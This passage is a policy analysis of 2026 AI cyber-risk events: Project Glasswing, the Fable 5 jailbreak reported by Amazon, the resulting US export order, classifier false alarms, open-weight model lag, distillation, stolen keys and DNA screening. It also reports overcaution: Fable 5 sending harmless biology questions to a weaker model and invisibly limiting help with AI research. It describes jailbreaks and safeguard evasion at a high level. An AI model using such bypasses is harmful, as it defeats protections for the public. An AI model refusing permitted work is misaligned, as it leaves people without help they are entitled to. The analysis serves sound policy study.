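Starting with the makers of widely used software made sense because a fix to Linux protects every hospital that runs it, including those outside Glasswing. But this approach left out many organisations that defend networks rather than write software. Two weeks after the launch, CISA, the main US cyber defence agency, still had no access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, but it is unclear whether that slowed its efforts to get access.

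Power, water and healthcare had little representation in Project Glasswing until 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying for access (Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026)). A small water company with one technician would struggle to lobby an AI developer. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members.

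According to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026), a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement without having been selected, partly because one of them was an outside contractor.

### Many flaws found, few known repairs

By late May, the first 50 or so partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The 10,000 total is based on what Anthropic and its partners chose to report.

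There is better evidence from more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself, because outside security firms checked some of the results.

| Open-source flaws, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Turned out to be real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
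| Maintainers had repaired, as far as Anthropic knew | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but more than a third were either false or less serious than the model had rated them. Repairing the flaws was a bigger problem. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The backlog has since grown. Anthropic (2026) says it had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects by 2 November and knew that 629 had been repaired, about 12 per cent. The true share is probably higher because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Outsiders have had trouble checking the count. In June, the security company VulnCheck found only 27 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, although Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories.

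Withholding the model gave defenders time, but they used that time mainly to find flaws, which was no longer the slow part. Anthropic has since put more money into repairs. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in usage credits for people who help secure open-source software. Anthropic also built the newer Mythos 5 into a security product that gives customers a list of flaws and suggested repairs but does not let them instruct the model. This seems a sensible way to widen access, since customers who cannot instruct the model have much less opportunity to ask it for an attack. In October, Anthropic added three levels of access for security professionals whose work it has verified.

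It is hard to say how much of a head start defenders got. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 had already performed close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. Nobody can count the attacks that failed because someone had fixed a flaw in time.

### The export order

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

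Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 as soon as it came out. Its researchers reported a prompting method that got the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter with White House officials on a call arranged for another purpose, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

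| Date, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Jassy told Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by Anthropic's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's order arrived |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Anthropic finished shutting off both models for all users |
| 26 June | The department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
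| 30 June | The department withdrew the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the text, says Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality, so it had to shut out Americans too.

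The letter of 26 June restored access only to Mythos 5, and only for organisations on a list that Lutnick could change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security problems itself, tell officials about malicious use and help set standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

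Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller list of promises. Anthropic will give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will also notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says some of this continues work it was already doing.

### Did the evidence justify the order?

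Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restriction, but officials gave reasons to reporters. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that he refused (Fortune (2026)). People close to Anthropic deny that the company refused, and say the officials gave no details of the threat.

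Officials already distrusted Anthropic. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that they had threatened the company with export controls a few weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation they linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos Preview. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off the organisation, a telecoms firm, without needing the threat. This quarrel and the one over Anthropic's attitude may explain why officials acted so quickly, but neither shows that Fable 5 was dangerous, and the government's case for that depended on the bypass being serious.

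Anthropic says that in its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, found the same flaws that Amazon's report said Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back.

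The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report software flaws and now sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she writes that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report. She says the software flaws in it were either publicly known or planted by the researchers, so the report did not show Fable 5 discovering an unknown flaw in real software. She considers the model's help ordinary defensive work, which developers cannot block without making the model worse at repairing code.

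Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, but she has no obvious reason to play down a real danger. In an open letter opposing the order, dozens of other security experts argued that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws (CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). Since Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report, the letter is useful evidence about how the models compare in daily work but provides little evidence about the bypass.

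The government's argument is stronger than its critics usually allow. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, what the bypass had produced so far matters less than what else it might unlock. Showing that GPT-5.5 can find the same simple flaws does not address this concern, because it does not show that GPT-5.5 can do the more dangerous things the bypass might make possible.

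Testing whether the same method could get Fable 5 to do things that only Mythos 5 can do would answer the question directly. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities, while the officials who spoke to FOX Business say a workaround gave access to all of them. Neither side has published results that would let outsiders decide who is right. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did say this about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the department needed an emergency order, but this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic.

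At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). Officials had only about a day between Jassy's call and the order, which is little time to evaluate a new jailbreak. They may have based the order mainly on earlier concerns about Mythos, with the bypass prompting them to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

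Anthropic's account of the bypass is more convincing on the public evidence. Moussouris read the report and supports that account, while the government has offered only assertions. Officials may have had secret evidence, but they could have shown it to Anthropic or Congress in private.

### The new classifier and its false alarms

Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests by risk. According to Anthropic, they should block plainly malicious work, such as writing ransomware. They also block legitimate professional work that closely resembles an attack, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, because Anthropic cannot yet tell who is asking. Ordinary debugging should get through. The classifiers also often block requests in a "safety margin" between ordinary debugging and the work they are meant to block, though these requests are probably harmless. Anthropic says the reported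 bypass got only requests in this margin past the classifiers.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic concedes that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, but does not say how many more.

Even a classifier with a small error rate can affect a lot of people, and when attackers are rare, most of the people it interrupts will have done nothing wrong. In a hypothetical case, one coding request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier stops 99 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

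The repair is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's defence of Fable 5. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find the flaws in the Amazon report, so blocked requests go to a model capable of the same work. The classifier can reduce the danger only if the method might have led Fable 5 to harder flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. That is the government's worry, which Anthropic had dismissed. Otherwise, the repair mainly reassured officials and inconvenienced programmers.

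Moussouris had warned that a repair would hamper defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that it did. She says the organisations that most need help now get a weaker model when the classifier wrongly flags them, and most will never qualify for Mythos. She also thinks other American developers will make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid a similar order. That is plausible, but she gives no measurements of either effect. The access levels that Anthropic introduced in October should help professionals who can prove what they do, but probably won't help volunteers who maintain small software projects in their spare time.

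### How serious is a jailbreak?

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack or target it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack.
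- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if they think the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is recorded as level 0, for information only.

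Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a widespread software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because any security scanner can detect the flaw.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass should also score zero, so the company has proposed a scale that would have supported its own position in its dispute with the government. This does not make the scale wrong. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests a similar scale that also gives low scores to jailbreaks that unlock only abilities already available elsewhere.

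But a scale that measures danger against existing tools gives the same jailbreak a lower score as those tools improve. A jailbreak that would have reached level 3 in January might score zero in December because several rivals offer the same help by then, even though a hospital with old software is in no less danger. The scale is therefore much more useful for deciding whether to withdraw one model than for judging whether the whole industry has become too dangerous.

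CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to assess each reported jailbreak by reproducing it and trying it on other companies' models. They would then choose a proportionate response, such as asking for a repair, limiting access to verified users or, in the worst cases, cutting off public access. If this process had existed in June, officials could have checked Anthropic's central claim before acting on the assumption that it was false.

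### Licensing by private letter

The order was the first known use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something. Kessler said that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, and that this one had no interagency review.

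Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The letter relied on powers not designed for public AI systems whose users send requests to a model without receiving a copy of it. It might also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, which courts have extended to published computer code. The order ended before the courts could settle these questions.

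Ten days before the letter, President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of frontier models and disclaimed any power to license them. Sources told FOX Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. Companies have little choice about the review if skipping it may mean losing their main product overnight. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

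Members of both parties at the hearing questioned whether the department should rely on enforcement like this instead of writing rules. Anthropic also objected to the procedure more than to the power. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeats that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets out a fair and open process.

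A fair process can be fast. If an attacker really had gained full use of Mythos 5, a government that took a month to hold hearings would have failed at its job. A better procedure would let officials act within hours on stated grounds, then require them to produce their evidence within days or let the order lapse. Even the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last 45 days, more than twice as long as this order did.

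### Controlling access by nationality

The order restricted access to Fable 5 by nationality, regardless of what people wanted to use it for. It barred a British nurse who wanted help with a spreadsheet, but not an American extortionist. Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones, so in practice the order shut out Americans too. Businesses whose software called Fable 5 automatically could lose the service even if all their staff were American. Glasswing partners also lost Mythos 5, although Anthropic had chosen them to repair software that much of the world relies on.

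Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries, according to Axios. The company's misuse cases from September show that some got in anyway through resellers. A person who disguises their location can probably disguise their nationality too.

The government soon moved away from using nationality to decide access. In a letter of 26 June, it approved named organisations and let all their employees, including foreign nationals, use Mythos 5. This was close to how Glasswing had worked from the start. An organisation is easier to check than an individual because it has a legal identity, security practices that others can inspect and a contract it could lose.

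Deciding which organisations to trust still takes judgement. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that officials approved 111 Glasswing members and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A published standard for membership might have prevented this dispute, or at least given the company a basis for appeal.

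Approving organisations one by one works for a few hundred defenders, but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it was open to both Americans and foreigners, and its safeguards against misuse again depended mainly on what users asked it to do.

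## Do limits on leading models lower the risk, and what do they cost?

Someone whom Fable 5 refuses to help can try another model, and several good ones are free to download. If one of them gives the same help, the refusal has achieved little. This is the most serious objection to restricting a leading model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave the objection its standard form in 2024. They argued that researchers studying open-weight models seldom measured how much a model added to what people could already do with the internet, closed models and other existing tools. Their paper was about decisions to publish weights, but the reasoning also applies to closed models. Anthropic made the same argument in June when it pointed out that rival models could find the flaws in Amazon's report.

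The argument that people can switch to another model applies only to tasks that the other model can do. Many models can write a convincing fake message from a bank, so limiting one of them protects hardly anyone. But AISI has reported only two models that can take over its hardest simulated network, and both belong to OpenAI. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading ones, and on what people do before those models catch up.

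### How far behind are open-weight models?

In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the December comparison. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out.

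Most other estimates put open models further behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, bases its estimate on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the gap for hacking.

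| Ability | Open-weight model | Estimate by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 3 months |
| General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | Raschka | 6 months |
| General | Leading models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| General | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 months |
| Length of tasks | Leading models | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 4 months |
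| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

Public tests probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, puts these models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On a well-known public coding test, GLM-5.2 got 75 per cent and Mythos Preview got 90. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 got 42 per cent and Mythos Preview got 80.

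It is unclear whether the gap in hacking is still closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025 and later one of four to seven months, so it seemed to be closing quickly. Barry's October estimate is at the upper end of the later range, but it comes from different tests and a different model.

There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, puts GLM-5.2 a few months behind there too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI graded only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so some answers may have been wrong.

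Results on The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended cyber range, show more concretely how far open-weight models lag. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, whose weights were due by late July, finished it in one of ten attempts. The first success by an open-weight model therefore came less than four months after the first by any model. Kimi K3 was still much weaker overall, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of turning a known browser flaw into an attack, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did in about 20.

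An attacker who switched to Kimi K3 would therefore have lost a lot of ability, but little else. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on a range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. Refusals barely hindered AISI's testing. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without an openly malicious purpose. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove the remaining refusals.

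### What is a six-month delay worth?

The usual reply to the substitution argument is that a lead of some months gives defenders time. AISI describes the gap as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders act.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model can exploit a weakness in 10,000 organisations. Once attackers have such a model, they break into 5 per cent of the still-vulnerable organisations each month. Defenders start repairs on the first day, and a fixed share of the still-vulnerable organisations finish each month. Attackers also start on the first day if the model is unrestricted, but a restriction makes them wait six months for an open-weight equivalent.

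Every vulnerable organisation is eventually either repaired or broken into. If defenders repair 20 per cent a month and attackers break into 5 per cent, attackers will end up breaking into one in five of the organisations that were vulnerable when the attacks began.

| Repaired each month | Victims without a delay | Victims with a six-month delay | Victims avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6,250 | 5,206 | 1,044 (17%) |
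| 20% | 2,000 | 524 | 1,476 (74%) |
| 50% | 909 | 14 | 895 (98%) |

A six-month delay prevents the most break-ins among organisations that can do a lot in that time but would lose many machines without it. Slow defenders make little use of the delay. Very fast ones use it well but need it less, because they would have escaped most of the attacks anyway.

Real defenders differ in speed about as much as the invented ones. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in a single version of Firefox. But Anthropic knew of repairs to only a small share of the open-source flaws it had reported, which is closer to the slowest row.

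A security fix also doesn't protect users until it reaches them. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The model didn't have to discover the flaws because the fixes showed where they were. Developers can close this gap by sending out updates faster, but keeping stronger models away from attackers doesn't close it.

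Biology has no equivalent of a software update, and six months is a short time to build new defences. A delay still has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare, since no one can misuse a model they don't yet have. On Righetti's central figures for a model that coaches people through laboratory work, a six-month delay would take roughly 0.4 of a percentage point off the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

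Another weakness of the substitution argument is that the substitutes keep improving. If each of six successive releases raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the one before, that chance almost triples, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little.

A rule that covered every developer would remove many of the substitutes, but no government can impose one alone while the best open-weight models come from another country. China may also be moving toward restrictions. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The measures were still in draft, and it isn't clear how they would apply to a general-purpose model that can do both.

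### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can't control an open-weight model after releasing it, but it can choose what to train the model on. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, including from the exercises that train the model by trial and reward. Its stated aim was "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability.

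*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the hacking material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81 per cent, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent.

The removal doubled Kimi's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still completed 81 per cent of the tasks. This is probably because Moonshot kept its general coding skills, and the skills needed to improve a program are usually enough to find ways to break it. The removal did lower Kimi's score below the 85.7 per cent achieved by DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model. Releasing Kimi therefore didn't give attackers a better tool than V4.1-Flash, which they can still use.

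Filtering seems to suit biology better, because writing software or summarising a contract requires very little knowledge of dangerous viruses. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dual-use biology filtered out. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of biological threats and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also largely resisted retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, over ten times as much as safeguards added after the main training could withstand.

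But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. They were also more than 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a much larger model may work out some of what its developer filtered out. In a smaller experiment that year, Anthropic's filter removed only about a third of a model's advantage over guessing on questions about weapons of mass destruction.

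Specialised biological models are harder to make safe by filtering their training data. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Other researchers later recovered part of the missing ability with fairly modest further training. The missing data for such models is mostly public, so filtering raises the skill an attacker needs but doesn't make the model permanently safe.

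### Copied models, stolen keys and resold access

Other developers can reproduce some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer collects many of another model's answers and trains its own model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce, so many of the accounts may have looked normal on their own.

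The Decoder reports that the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of copying Fable through its outputs. It suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at hacking, because a model that refuses to write attacks gives a copier none to learn from. If so, Fable's safeguards limited what rivals could copy as well as what customers could do. Any such protection was brief, since Moonshot's next model scored 81 per cent on the company's hacking test about three months later.

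Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it was illicit distillation.

Thieves can also take over a legitimate customer's access. A company's software connects to a model with a key, a secret code that works like a password. In one break-in linked to ShinyHunters, the attackers stole such keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks do little against this, because the account belongs to a real company that passed them. The developer has to notice unusual activity, such as a shop's account probing other organisations' networks.

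Resellers cause a similar problem. They buy access in a country where the developer offers its service and resell it to people elsewhere, so the developer sees one customer when there may be dozens. The platform that gave life scientists access to Claude worked this way.

A person with stolen or resold access still faces the model's refusals and classifiers, so these leaks weaken a restriction but don't remove it. The exception is access that belongs to customers with looser limits, such as verified defenders or biologists in programmes that give them a more permissive model. Thieves have more reason to target these customers' keys than anyone else's.

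### What legitimate users lose

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. It chose this over delaying the release for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. As a result, even a patient who wanted help with blood test results got the weaker model.

In August, Anthropic reported that a new classifier had cut these diversions of biology questions to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in its testing. Anthropic did not publish the share of harmless questions that the classifier stopped either before or after the change, so the remaining error rate is unknown.

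Patients and students gained most from the update. Fable 5 still diverted requests about professional biology research and drug development, where Anthropic believes AI could do the most good. Anthropic's examples show why a better classifier can't fully solve this. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom. A request for help with either can look much like a request for help with a weapon. Anthropic now offers verified life scientists more permissive safeguards, but a researcher who is between jobs or works at an obscure institute may find it hard to qualify.

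The effect of an earlier safeguard on ordinary use has been measured better. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that classifiers aimed mainly at chemical weapons raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or about one conversation in 260. This is an average over all users, and the rate could be much higher in some professions. If one conversation in 100 came from a chemist and all the extra refusals fell on chemists, 38 per cent of their conversations would be affected. To show that its safeguards rarely block legitimate work, a developer would have to publish the rate for the professions they affect most.

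Anthropic gives no rate for security work, though it says Fable 5's safety margin was wider than any earlier model's. Defenders may also need a model at short notice, with no time to apply for special access. During the break-in by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more, according to The Next Web. Moonshot says open-weight models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at.

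Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, arguing that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital cannot change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The argument is weaker for Hugging Face, which has skilled staff and did adapt. Capable defenders and capable attackers seem to benefit most from an unrestricted model. A small hospital supplier is neither, and mostly depends on other people's fixes.

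Foreign users learned in June 2026 that the US government could cut off their access to a model with a single letter. Nobody can withdraw a copy of an open-weight model that is already on a user's machine. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three months, so a foreign company that wants a strong model beyond Washington's reach has a good reason to choose a Chinese one. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies switched after the export order, but if the shift were widespread, American developers' safeguards and monitoring would cover fewer users.

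A limit on frontier weights would leave some of the best-known benefits of open models in place. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone. Models like these are far below any proposed threshold. Only users who need both the strongest abilities and full control of the model would be worse off, such as a hospital that wants to use a frontier model on records it is not allowed to send to anyone else.

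### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. In December, Axios reported that David Sacks had described Dario Amodei's November plan for legislation as regulatory capture. Others had made the charge earlier, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. When Anthropic published its report on Chinese espionage in 2025, he accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that open models would be "regulated out of existence".

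The charge that limits favour large companies has some basis in economics. An audit costs much the same whatever the size of the company. A hypothetical $2 million audit would take 4 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earns $50 million, but 0.04 per cent for one that earns $5 billion. Restricted access can also strengthen the largest firms, because a developer that chooses who gets its best model will tend to choose important customers.

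At launch, Fable 5's safeguards also limited help with developing frontier language models, and users could not see when this was happening. A researcher who got a poor result could not tell whether the model had failed or the safeguards had limited its help. Fortune (2026) reports that open-source researchers objected, as did safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limits visible, but did not remove them. Anthropic lists automated AI research among its main risks, but it should expect suspicion when it stops its product from helping people build competing ones.

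Supporters of regulation answer that the main proposals exempt small companies. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both reserve their heavier duties for large developers. Any developer that needed an audit under the FRONTIER Act would have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so the hypothetical $2 million would be less than 1 per cent of its yearly AI spending. Some of the evidence of danger also comes from governments rather than from companies that might profit from it. British and American government testers found in their own tests that leading models have hacking abilities, and the NCSC has seen the attacks.

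It is more useful to ask whom a rule would hurt than why its supporters want it, since their motives don't settle whether the rule is good. Amodei proposes that a company wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. This would probably slow the leaders most, including Anthropic, and let their rivals catch up. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to want that. A ban on publishing frontier weights would not hurt Anthropic and would remove some of its cheapest competitors. Such a ban may still be right for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but lawmakers should want evidence for it from people who don't sell closed models.

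The US government has so far left open models largely alone. Mozilla writes that the government debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models did not yet cover them. Any effort by leading companies to outlaw their open-weight rivals has had little success.

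## Which policy responses fit which risk?

An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards still has to buy DNA, break into a network or take control of a pump. Defences at those steps work no matter which model the attacker used, even one that anybody can download. The Frontier Model Forum expects such defences to become critical as models get cheaper and as more developers become able to train capable ones without safeguards.

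Several imperfect defences can together provide good protection if they fail for different reasons. If a model refuses nine in ten dangerous requests, and a second defence stops nine in ten of the rest, only one in a hundred gets through. But a cover story that gets a request past the model may also get it past a classifier that reads the same words. The same story is much less likely to fool a DNA supplier who phones the laboratory where the customer claims to work.

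### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Under synthesis screening, the supplier checks the order and the customer before making the DNA. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that software compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", mostly from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and flags the order if one of them is the best match. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent standards consistently recommend that suppliers verify every customer's identity, but ask for proof of a legitimate use only when an order contains a sequence of concern.

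The supplier is a good place to act because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material. The supplier also knows exactly what the customer wants made and where to send it, while an AI company sees only a conversation.

AI has made the matching harder. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used open-source design software to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer. The screening tools of the time could not reliably recognise the new versions. The team then helped to repair the tools, and *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) reports that the repaired tools flagged 97 per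 cent of the redesigned sequences.

A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the repaired tools would still work if a customer ordered only short pieces of DNA. Two of four repaired tools coped well with pieces of just 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and newer versions of the other two improved. The paper also cites laboratory work on harmless proteins, which suggests that current design software struggles to produce a protein that both works and escapes the repaired tools. But Wittmann and colleagues expect sequence matching to become less effective as design software improves, and nobody yet has a working tool that can judge an unfamiliar sequence by what it does.

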